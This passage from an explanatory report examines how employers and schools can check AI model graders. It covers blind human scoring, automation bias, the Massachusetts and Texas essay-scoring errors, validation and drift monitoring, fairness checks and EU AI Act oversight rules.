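Step 4 is harder than step 3 because the model has usually cited nothing for the engineer to check. To confirm that the memo names no alternative, she has to read the whole page, which takes three minutes, whereas one sentence is enough to prove that it names one. Confirming that something is missing from a large program can take much longer, and reviewers in a hurry will be tempted to accept the model's finding without checking it.

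Suppose the model gave the memo its 15 points and cited the sentence "I matched them by email address, which is more robust". The engineer, scoring blind, gives the memo 0 because the current rubric requires a consequence and this sentence doesn't include one. She gives structure its 15 points. She also finds four tests at the bottom of the main program file, checks that they fail when she breaks the merge function, and awards 10 points for them.

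When the software reveals the model's levels, she disagrees with two of them. For one, the quotation is genuine but doesn't support the level. She rereads the memo for another rejected alternative, finds none, and keeps her 0. For the other, the model's output is correct that there are no test files, but it leaves out the tests inside the program. The new total is 40 + 10 + 15 + 10 + 0 = 75, and the candidate still passes.

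The totals of 80 and 75 are close, so comparing only those would have hidden that the model got two of the five levels wrong. If she had stopped after correcting the memo, the total would have been 65 and the company would have rejected someone who deserved to pass. At 75, the result depends on the structure criterion, because losing those points would lower the total to 60. The company should ask a second engineer to score that criterion blind before it tells the candidate anything.

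Some research also supports checking the evidence separately from the level. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared scores for mathematical proofs that 30 students in a university course wrote for a five-part problem. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and OpenAI's o3-mini each graded every submission with the same rubric. The two assistants chose the same level for the quality of the solutions 87% of the time, while the model matched the graduate assistant 67% of the time and the undergraduate 63%.

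When the model disagreed with the assistants, it had often found a real mistake but assigned a lower level for it than they did. The rubric let graders decide whether an error was major or minor, and the model tended to choose the harsher reading. It also took off points for skipped steps that the course allowed and for approaches that differed from the instructor's. A reviewer who only confirmed that the error existed would have approved all of these scores.

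The assistants made a different kind of mistake. When they disagreed with each other, one of them had often overlooked an error. A reviewer who scores blind and then overrules the model would therefore discard some of the model's most useful results. The study is small, uses an older and fairly cheap model, and has no independent set of correct scores. On the final part, agreement was 33% between the model and either assistant and 93% between the assistants, but these figures may also reflect how that part depended on earlier ones.

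### How people behave when they see a machine's score

The checker scores the work before seeing the AI's score because of two well-known tendencies. Anchoring is the tendency to give a number close to one already seen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the available evidence contradicts it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing and works much like a cutoff in hiring.

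The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure. But when experts crossed the threshold to side with the AI against their own first estimate, they introduced an error more often than they corrected one. They crossed it in 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI. This corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or 7% of all estimates made with the AI.

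The 7% is a share of all estimates, including the many where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the risk when the expert is right and the AI is wrong must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and people's estimates vary from day to day, so some of the 38 might have changed anyway. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review of other medical studies that found rates of 6% to 11% using the same kind of count.

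To measure anchoring, they fitted the final estimate as a weighted combination:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

The experts gave the AI's estimates almost as much weight as their own. That can be reasonable, since averaging two good independent estimates usually improves on either. But the AI's estimate still influenced them when it was poor, although less strongly. As a rough example of the effect on hiring, if an engineer who would have given 64 points sees the model's score of 80 first and gives it a weight of 0.44, her score becomes 0.56 × 64 + 0.44 × 80, or about 71, and she passes a candidate she would have failed.

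The countdown increased the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. The experts abandoned a correct answer 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown, but their average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without. Each average is based on 19 cases. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence after seeing a score is poor evidence that she has checked it.

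Counting tumour cells is very different from scoring a memo. Rosbach and colleagues describe a somewhat closer 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people predicted students' performance with an AI's help. There too, people with less time stayed closer to the AI's number, and those who knew more about the task found it easier to move away from it.

In another experiment, this one on hiring itself, University of Washington researchers had people choose job candidates with recommendations from an AI that favoured a particular race (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). According to *BiasLab* (2026), people who had no AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates, but those who saw the biased recommendations picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. The 90% is the highest figure, not the average. People without the AI had no preference between the groups, so those who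 followed its advice didn't have to give up a view they already held. A reviewer may be in the same position when she sees a score for a borderline candidate before forming her own opinion.

Both experiments suggest that a person at the end of the process is a weak safeguard if she sees the machine's answer first, though neither the 7% nor the 90% predicts how often an engineer would wrongly approve a rubric score. Scoring blind first won't remove anchoring completely. Rosbach's experts had all made an independent estimate, and many still moved towards the AI's. But locked entries provide a record of any such change, so the company can require the engineer to cite a line or a sentence whenever she changes her own level after seeing the model's, just as she must when she changes the model's level.

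### Staged unblinding in practice

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate version of this procedure, called staged unblinding, to check Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader. Gemini had scored AI-written answers to business school case questions against rubrics that a model had derived from instructors' solutions. Three people trained in grading such cases then worked through seven steps.

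| Step | What the rater does | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judges whether the question and the instructor's solution are usable | The answer, the machine's rubric and its score |
| 2 | Writes a rubric with at least three criteria | The same |
| 3 | Scores the answer against this rubric | The machine's rubric and score |
| 4 | Rates the machine's rubric | The machine's score |
| 5 | Rates the machine's score and reasoning | Nothing |
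| 6 | Compares the two rubrics | Nothing |
| 7 | Compares the two scores | Nothing |

All three raters judged the same ten answers. The scores they gave before seeing the machine's had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the machine's scores, which were higher by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Only 40% of the scores were within ten points of each other. After seeing the machine's scores, the raters called 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they preferred the machine's score or considered it equivalent to their own.

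So the raters accepted most of the scores that differed from their own by more than ten points. Patel and colleagues see this as endorsement by experts who had first worked independently, and that reading has some merit. But each rater had used a different rubric, and only 47% of their scores were within ten points of one another, so they may have reasonably accepted that a different standard leads to a different score. They may also have deferred to a fluent explanation, and the experiment can't separate the two. The percentages are based on at most 30 judgements, from three raters and ten answers.

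Whichever explanation is right, the order of the steps revealed the difference. A company that shows reviewers the model's score and asks whether it is acceptable might hear "yes" 96% of the time and conclude that the grader is almost perfect. On a 100-point scale with a cutoff of 70, a gap of more than ten points could decide the outcome for many candidates.

The company shouldn't repeat step 2 for each candidate, because candidates would then face different standards. Step 2 is more useful before the company finalizes its rubric, when an engineer who writes her own criteria may notice something the official ones leave out. Reviewers can still use steps 3, 5 and 7 to check a single score, with everyone using the same rubric.

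### What a proper check costs

If the engineer has to score the deciding criteria herself, it is unclear how much time the model saves. Of the studies described so far, only the Purdue study reports how long a person took to review a model's scores. The coordinator spent 12 seconds per statement. That can't be enough for a proper check, since the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues needed a median of 4.7 minutes to score a text against a rubric by hand. Rosbach's experts also relied more heavily on the AI under a countdown of about 12 seconds.

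Invented but plausible times for the customer-list exercise show where savings could come from. Suppose an engineer needs 12 minutes to judge structure, 5 for the candidate's tests and 3 for the memo, or 20 minutes in all. She needs another 4 minutes to compare her levels with the model's, check its citations and record the result. A full review of the candidate with 80 points therefore takes 24 minutes, 4 more than scoring by hand.

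Many submissions don't need a full reading. A candidate who scores nothing for correct output can reach 60 at most and cannot pass, so the engineer only has to check that the failed test was fair, which might take 6 minutes. A candidate with all 60 points from the tests needs to meet only one of the other three criteria to pass, and the engineer can usually decide this from the memo in 3 minutes. Suppose that of 2,000 submissions, 800 fall into the first group, 800 into the second, and 400 need a full reading.

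| Method | Calculation in minutes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Score every judgement criterion by hand | 2,000 × 20 | 667 |
| Review the model's scores, deciding criteria only | 800 × 6 + 800 × 7 + 400 × 24 | 333 |
| Score by hand, deciding criteria only | 800 × 6 + 800 × 3 + 400 × 20 | 253 |

Reviewing the model's scores takes half as long as scoring everything by hand, but the saving comes entirely from the automated tests and the cutoff. An engineer who uses both without the model finishes 80 hours sooner than one who reviews the model's scores, because she has nothing to compare or record.

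The objection therefore holds for a company that wants a pass-or-fail decision and intends to check every score properly. The model saves labour only on submissions that nobody checks in full, so the company has to choose those carefully and know how often their scores are wrong. If the company also wants full scores to rank candidates or give them feedback, the third method is not a substitute.

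The 80 extra hours do provide a second reading. In the proof course, the assistants overlooked errors, and the model often identified real ones. In the example, the engineer found the tests that the model had missed, and in another case the model might find tests she missed. A company that values a second reading should budget the hours for it as a way to make fewer mistakes.

An organization that can't fully review every candidate can reduce the work without making each check superficial. Software can verify quotations, rerun tests and recalculate the total with almost no human effort, so the engineer can spend the time judging whether the evidence supports the level and whether the model overlooked anything. In the four hours she spent, the Purdue coordinator could have checked about 34 memos at 7 minutes each and identified the sentence that earned or lost each candidate the points.

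## Checking the scoring system as a whole

An engineer who reviews candidates one at a time can correct every wrong level she finds and still miss faults that appear only across many scores. For example, if the model gives most memos slightly too much credit, each score may look defensible on its own.

| Fault | Why a review of one score misses it | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset: scores are a few points too high or too low for everyone | Each score looks reasonable | The average gap between the model's scores and blind human scores |
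| Drift: scores shift after a change to the model or prompt | The reviewer sees only the current score | The same stored submissions, scored before and after the change |
| Unequal results between groups | One candidate can't show a pattern | Pass rates and scoring gaps for each group |
| Failure to predict performance | The score may follow the rubric perfectly | How well high and low scorers later do the job |

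Rare errors go unnoticed because nobody knows which of several thousand scores to review. Massachusetts had this problem with its school essays in 2025.

### The Massachusetts essays

Massachusetts uses a rubric to score the English essays in the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). According to the state education department's page *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, pupils in grades 3 to 5 can get 4 points for developing ideas and 3 for correct English. A computer gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and trained people also score 10% of the essays. In grade 10, a computer and a person each score every essay. Any essay the computer can't score goes to a person.

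The software works from thousands of essays that people have already scored, so it may differ a lot from a language model with a rubric in its prompt. The state also tested automated scoring years earlier. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Analyzing the Use of Automated Scoring on Next-Generation MCAS Essays* (2019) describes a pilot on one 2017 essay, in which a scoring engine agreed very closely with expert scorers. A larger study then rescored nearly 400,000 answers from 2018, after students had received their official results.

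In summer 2025, the department sent preliminary results to school districts and gave them a set period to report problems. In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores didn't fit their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, told Boston.com (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025) that one essay's score was off by one point and another's by two. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

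The department told its testing contractor, Cognia, which investigated and had the affected essays rescored. A further check covered the score distributions of randomly selected batches. The department attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue that it said was over by early August. It said the errors affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, and an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. Those figures are inconsistent, because 1,400 essays in 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

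ClassCloud, an AI company that publishes a newsletter for schools, reports that Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays. She found that the software took off points without good reason, such as when pupils quoted the passage without quotation marks. This is one official's judgement, reported second-hand. If she is right, a temporary fault doesn't explain these deductions, and rescoring 1,400 essays wouldn't have fixed the problem.

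It is unclear why the human check didn't find the errors first. If the 10% was a random sample, it should have included about 140 of the 1,400 wrong scores. That is enough to reveal the problem, although Crocker-Roberge suggested that 10% might be too little. The problem is more likely how the staff used the sample. Trained people often differ by a point, so 140 extra disagreements among 75,000 essays would hardly change the overall rate of agreement. To catch the errors, someone has to look into each large gap, such as a 0 from the computer and a 6 from a person.

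### How many scores to check

If a share p of scores is wrong, a random sample of n scores contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Massachusetts, the error rate p was 1,400 / 750,000, or 0.19%. A sample of 300 essays would have a 43% chance of containing at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,600 essays, and the checker would still have to recognize the error.

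Checking suspicious scores is much faster. Suppose 10% of the zeros on long essays are wrong. The figure is made up, but a pupil who writes a full page rarely deserves a zero.

| Essays checked | Chance of an error in a random sample (0.19% wrong) | Chance of an error among zeros on long essays (10% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 96% |
| 300 | 43% | Almost 100% |
| 1,600 | 95% | Almost 100% |

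For the company with the customer lists, random sampling is an even worse way to find rare errors. At the Massachusetts rate, about 4 of its 2,000 submissions would have a wrong score, and an engineer would have to check about 1,050 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. She should start with combinations that look odd, such as a long memo with a 0, a program that passes every test but gets no points for structure, or a nearly empty file with full marks.

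Essays wrongly received zeros even before AI scoring. The Texas Tribune (2018) reported that this happened to dozens of essays in one Texas district in 2016, when people did the scoring. In another district, a teacher with scoring experience read the essays that received zeros and found them not much different in quality from essays with higher scores.

Texas also shows how often rescoring changes a score when someone already suspects a mistake. According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, schools submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests for rescoring, and 28% of those changed. The state doesn't allow rescoring to lower a score, so ordinary disagreement between scorers can show up only as an increase. The 28% is therefore not an estimate of the error rate, even for the submitted tests.

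Targeted checks find only the kinds of error someone thought to look for. In *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, Kang, a Massachusetts parent who audits AI evaluations of code, argues that the 1,400 known scoring errors are only the ones obvious enough to discover. An essay that gets a 4 but deserves a 6 doesn't look suspicious, and few people complain about a score that is too high. A company therefore also needs to check a random sample to estimate how common errors are. If it finds no errors in 300 random scores, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1% (a rule of thumb: 3 divided by the sample size), which could still mean up to 20 wrong scores in 2,000.

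The distribution of scores can also point to a problem. *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, from the Texas teachers' association ATPE, reports that about half of the state's third-graders got 0 out of 10 on an essay and nobody got 9 or 10. The software might have been too harsh, or the question might have been too hard for eight-year-olds. To find out which, someone has to read a few dozen of the essays that scored 0.

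An audit should include the parts of a score that don't come from a model. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 Texas students had gained credit when experts reviewed short typed answers that the automated engine hadn't scored. The problem was the rules about which answers to accept, and the agency gave the example of a student who types "ferst" for "first". The hidden tests in a coding exercise can also fail candidates because of rules about which answers to accept.

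### Validation before use

Before relying on a model grader, an employer should have two people independently score a sample of real submissions without seeing the model's scores. The employer can then measure how well the two people agree with each other, as well as with the model.

In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed the best-known thresholds for such a comparison, with essay tests in mind.

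| Comparison | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Drop from the agreement between two people | Less than 0.10 |
| Average difference between machine and human scores | At most 0.15 standard deviations |
| The same difference within any group of test takers | At most 0.10 standard deviations |

The standard deviation on the customer-list exercise is about 13 points, so 0.15 standard deviations is about 2 points. The company should check the second threshold together with the first. If two engineers agree at only 0.50, a model at 0.45 has dropped very little, but the engineers' low agreement means the company should fix the rubric before testing any model.

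The main American professional guidance, the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, is much more general. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2024), by Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at the testing organization ETS, builds on it. They argue that scores from generative models need more supporting evidence than scores from older software because it is harder to see how the models reach a score and their scores can vary. They recommend documenting the choice of model and prompt, comparing the scores with human ratings both at the start and during use, showing that scores stay consistent over time, and having experts read responses at every score level.

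A correlation can't detect an average difference between the model's scores and a human's, so that difference should be tested separately. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on handwritten exams in a computer graphics course at a Saudi university. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, graded a sample of papers before seeing any of the model's grades. On 20 papers, the two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.97, but the model's average was 12.13 out of 20, which was 0.68 marks higher than the instructor's 11.45.

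That is about 0.25 standard deviations, so a grader with an almost perfect correlation fails the 0.15 threshold. On a 100-point scale, the excess would be 3.4 points, enough to pass candidates who deserve 67 to 69 when the cutoff is 70.

AlGhamdi also calculated the limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of the individual differences:

average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

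Here the model's total could be anywhere from 0.66 marks below the instructor's to 2.01 above it, and two marks can change a student's grade. The paper's discussion reverses the directions, giving 0.66 above and 2.01 below.

The true excess may be larger. AlGhamdi compared the two sets of grades before calculating these figures and revised 19 of the 440 marks. He raised eight of his own to match the model's and overrode seven of the model's. On 15 other papers, where he changed nothing, the model's first run was 1.18 marks too high on average. The samples are small and the papers differ, so part of the gap may be due to chance. An employer should still calculate the offset before anyone revises a score.

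Total scores can also agree even when the model scores one criterion badly. For two parts of one question, about refresh rates and frame rates, the weighted kappas were only 0.26 and 0.15. The model tended to give marks for correct definitions even when the student hadn't dealt with the misleading advice in the question. So the employer should compare scores on each criterion.

### A worked audit

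In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) audited an AI grader on a task very close to a written work sample. In their experiment, 1,174 adults in Argentina read an email from a fictional boss and a short business report, then wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some had an AI assistant. GPT-5-mini scored each reply ten times against a rubric with examples for every level, and the researchers averaged the scores.

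They then drew a random sample of 117 replies, about 10% of the total. The sample proportionally represented each version of the task, both education groups, people with and without the assistant, and scores above and below the median. Two economics students scored these replies by hand with the same rubric, without knowing which group a writer belonged to or what the experiment was testing. The researchers told them not to mark down replies for seeming good enough to be AI-written.

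| Comparison with the model's average score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| First student | 0.918 |
| Second student | 0.950 |
| Average of the two students | 0.951 |
| Another researcher's AI grading, with a separately written rubric | 0.936 |

Much of this audit is worth copying, especially the blind scoring and the deliberate mix of strong and weak replies. But Cruces and colleagues don't report two things an employer would want to know: how well the students agreed with each other, and the average difference between the human and model scores. Most points on their graph lie close to the line of equal scores, so a large average difference is unlikely, but a difference of a few tenths of a point would be hard to see.

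A small constant offset wouldn't affect Cruces and colleagues' main result, because they compare groups and the same error in both groups cancels out. But it could change who passes an employer's fixed cutoff. An offset that differs between groups could distort the experiment, for example if an OpenAI model favours replies written with an OpenAI assistant. Cruces and colleagues regraded everything with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3.0. The assistant's estimated benefit grew somewhat with Claude and shrank somewhat with Gemini, while the estimate of how far the assistant narrowed the education gap hardly changed.

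### Monitoring for drift

A validation result applies to one combination of model, prompt and rubric. AlGhamdi fixed the model version and turned off automatic updates, then had 15 papers graded again a week later. No paper crossed a grade boundary. An employer should fix the version too, but will eventually have to change it because providers retire old models.

The pass rate is a poor way to detect a shift in scores. Suppose half of the candidates normally pass, scores have a standard deviation of about 13, and an update adds 2 points to every score. The pass rate then rises by about 6 percentage points. The pass rates of two intakes of 200 candidates can easily differ by up to 10 percentage points by chance, so nobody would have reason to suspect the update.

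The company can instead keep 50 old submissions and score them again after every change. If the difference between two scores for the same submission normally has a standard deviation of 4 points, the average change over 50 submissions has a margin of error of about 1.96 × 4 / √50, or 1.1 points. A 2-point shift in the average would exceed that margin, and because the submissions are the same, the likely cause would be the change in scoring.

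Rescoring a stored set won't reveal a fault that comes and goes between checks. To catch one, the company needs to mix control submissions, whose correct scores it already knows, in with the real ones. Casabianca and colleagues describe the same practice for monitoring human raters. If Massachusetts had put one control among every 100 essays, it would have had about 7,500 controls. If the fault affected essays at random, about 14 of those controls would have received a wrong score. A zero on a control essay whose correct score is 6 would be too far off to be an ordinary difference of opinion.

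Blank files and reference answers are easy controls, so the set should include harder ones. Castleman, Shen and colleagues describe a way to make them in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They took a résumé that met a job's requirements and removed some required qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew which version was better. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better résumé in 96% of pairs, but many of the nine models they tested were right less than 95% of the time.

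The company could do the same with a memo. If it deletes the sentence that gives the reason for a trade-off, the total should fall by exactly 15 points. If it changes only the candidate's name, the total should stay the same.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Many scoring systems send some of the work to people. In Texas, people review at least a quarter of the machine's scores, according to The Texas Tribune. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has also had essays on its reading and language tests automatically rescored when a student is within one point of the next performance level. A state law will require this rescoring by hand for certain tests from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

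ClassCloud reports that New Jersey's contractor expected about 25% of responses on the state's 2026 tests to go to human scorers. The newsletter presents this as a warning, but it also quotes a state spokesperson saying that machines alone scored about 90% of essays the year before. On those figures, people are doing a larger share of the scoring than they did that year.

A score close to a cutoff, such as 69, isn't necessarily uncertain, but it is worth reviewing because a small error would change the result. AlGhamdi's system flagged 46 of 60 papers, mostly because their totals were within two marks of a grade boundary. Flagging that many papers saves little work. A rule like the Texas one, which covers only scores just below the next level, selects fewer cases but can't find people who passed on a score that was too high.

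The other approach is to have people grade the cases where the model is least confident. AlGhamdi cites a study of a calculus exam at ETH Zürich in which GPT-5's scores accounted for 85% of the variance in the teaching assistants' scores. A strict confidence filter raised that to 95% but left people to grade about 70% of the items. In an earlier study there with an older model, about 95% of the students the model passed deserved to pass, but it passed only about half of the students who deserved it. If an employer's AI grader makes the same kind of error, people should focus on checking the rejections.

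An employer can test whether the model's low-confidence results are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the pass-or-fail result is wrong for 100 of 2,000 candidates, and the model flags the 500 cases about which it is least confident. Flagging 500 cases at random would catch about 25 of the errors. If the model's flagged cases contain 70, the error rate is 14% among them and 2% among the rest, so the confidence is useful. If they contain only 27, flagging by confidence is barely better than flagging at random.

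This test requires blind human scores for some of the cases the model didn't flag. If the model scored 2% of these cases wrongly, a random sample of 150 would include at least one error 95% of the time. Employers are likely to skip this step because they hoped not to read these cases. A second model can't replace the human scorers, because it would probably make many of the same confident mistakes as the first.

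### Comparing results between groups

The usual first check for unequal results is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US federal guidelines. It divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.80 counts as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure substantially disadvantages that group.

| Pool | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
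| Medium | 100 of 200 (50%) | 38 of 100 (38%) | 0.76 |
| Small | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Small, with one fewer pass | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Large | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | 0.82 |

In the small pool, one candidate's result moves the ratio from acceptable to alarming. Even if every candidate had a 50% chance of passing, group B's ratio would fall below 0.80 about 27% of the time. The large pool satisfies the rule, yet a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. An employer should look at the size of the gap and a significance test as well as the ratio, and combine several intakes if each one is small.

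The ratio also can't show where a gap comes from. The groups may have had different chances to learn the skill, the exercise may favour one of them for reasons unrelated to the job, or the model may score their work differently. Blind human scores help separate the last explanation from the others. If the model scores group A's work 1 point higher than people do and group B's work 3 points lower, it shifts the gap 4 points in group A's favour compared with the human scores.

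Removing names from work samples doesn't rule out bias. If a memo rubric rewarded grammar, a model that scored English learners as harshly as the one Kucia and colleagues tested could disadvantage applicants who learned English later in life, even with no other information about them.

Most of the available evidence on group differences comes from résumés. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's ratings of 736 real résumés with human ratings and found that racial and gender differences were no larger in the model's ratings. That is mildly reassuring, but the human ratings may have been biased themselves, and GPT-4 is an old model. Castleman and colleagues used pairs of equally qualified résumés, so they didn't need human ratings as a standard. They found that some models favoured Black candidates and women for certain jobs, including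 software engineering, so an employer can't assume it knows the direction of a bias before testing for it.

### Agreement with people and performance on the job

Vaishampayan and colleagues also found that the model's ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones. Either the model or the human raters may have misjudged the résumés. High agreement can also be misleading. Castleman and colleagues point out that people also make invalid and biased hiring decisions, so a model that copies them perfectly will copy their mistakes.

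To find out whether scores are valid, the company has to compare them with how well people do the job. The supervisors who rate performance shouldn't know the scores, because the scores can influence their ratings and inflate the correlation, as in the contaminated studies that Roth and colleagues excluded.

Few employers have enough hires for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

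n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Roth and colleagues found an observed correlation of .26 for work samples, and the company would need about 114 hires to detect a correlation of that size. If it hires only from the top half of scorers, range restriction lowers the expected correlation to about .16, and it would need about 300 hires who had all done the same exercise. By the time it had that many, the exercise and the model would probably both have changed.

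The quicker option is to give the exercise to current employees, as 53 of the 54 studies behind the .33 estimate did. About 114 programmers would be enough if their abilities vary about as much as the applicants' do. The company could have both the model and its engineers score the submissions, then check how well each set of scores correlates with the supervisors' ratings. A small difference between the two correlations would mean little with so few people. A large one could show that either the model or the engineers are giving credit for something irrelevant to the job.

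None of the studies of model graders described so far made this comparison for work samples, so an employer has to collect its own evidence that the scores predict who will do the job well.

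## What law and model providers require of the human reviewer

Suppose the customer-list company rejects a candidate with 65 points because its model grader gave 0 for tests and 0 for the memo. The engineer who reviews the result checks that 40 + 10 + 15 + 0 + 0 makes 65, sees that this is below 70, and approves the rejection. She never opens the program, so she misses the four tests at the bottom of the main file, which would have raised the total to 75. Her review wouldn't count as human involvement under several laws, and under others it makes no difference whether anyone reviewed the score.

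### Which scoring the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses listed in its Annex III include recruitment and selection. They also include admission to schools and universities and the evaluation of learning outcomes (Limante, 2026, in *AI in Education*). Rubric scoring can therefore be high-risk in both hiring and education.

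On its *Employment* page, the European Commission classifies as high-risk a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers on language and substance, then ranks the applicants to determine who gets an interview. This closely resembles scoring a memo. The Commission also classifies a ranking tool as high-risk when recruiters can override its recommendations, because the scores are still a primary input to the decision. By that reasoning, a tool like HackerRank's, which determined which internship applications staff read first, would also be high-risk if an employer used it in the EU.

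The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, a tool that proposes grades for assignments that count is high-risk, but one that only calculates a weighted average of existing grades is exempt. In the company's process, a system that chooses the levels would be high-risk, while a separate system that only adds up the points would be exempt. The engineer who only confirmed the total therefore did not check the high-risk step.

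The order of human and machine work also matters. The Commission exempts a tool that looks for anomalies in grades instructors have already given, if a person investigates whatever it flags. A company whose engineers score everything by hand, then use a model to look for inconsistencies, might qualify. Its case would be weaker if the model rescored every submission and the engineers routinely changed their scores to match. The exemptions don't apply to profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's performance at work, so a system that scores applicants' ability may not qualify for any of them.

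None of these examples settles the law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, states in its section on general principles that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft in November. It also reaches the same conclusion, that a system can be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

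### Human oversight under Article 14

The law requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). It lists five things the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability in Article 14 | What it could mean for the engineer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Know that the grader misses tests inside the main program file |
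| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that a displayed score of 65 may influence her own judgement |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know which version of the memo criterion produced the 0 |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Change the 0 for tests to 10 |
| Intervene or stop the system | Halt scoring if memos aren't reaching the model |

A company that builds a grader for its own use from a commercial model and its own prompt and rubric would probably be both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An engineer who can't open the submission, or whose manager never lets her change a score, wouldn't meet that standard.

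Article 14 doesn't specify how many scores a person must check or how long a check should take. It requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, not for hiring. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the overseer just has to remain aware of it. The experiment with pathology experts suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard, but the Act doesn't require blind scoring.

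The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows certain official technical standards, but most of these are unfinished. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the update. In the meantime, a company can consult guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

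### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

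A useful answer for the candidate who scored 65 would be that a model assigned the levels, the cutoff was 70, and she got 0 for tests because the model found none. She could then reply that the tests are at the bottom of the main file. Telling her only "Your submission did not meet our standard" wouldn't help her. But Article 86 doesn't give her a right to a new score, or even to have anyone read her reply.

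*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the right to explanation in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent one. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. It may matter most where a human takes a real part in the decision, since the data protection rules mainly concern decisions where no human does.

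### When the EU duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. For the uses in Annex III, including recruitment and education, they apply from 2 December 2027, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says this date is fixed, regardless of when the standards are ready.

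Systems already in use before that date are subject to the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore start using a grader in 2027 and remain outside the rules for some time. It is unclear whether replacing a retired model would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include those at many state schools and universities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

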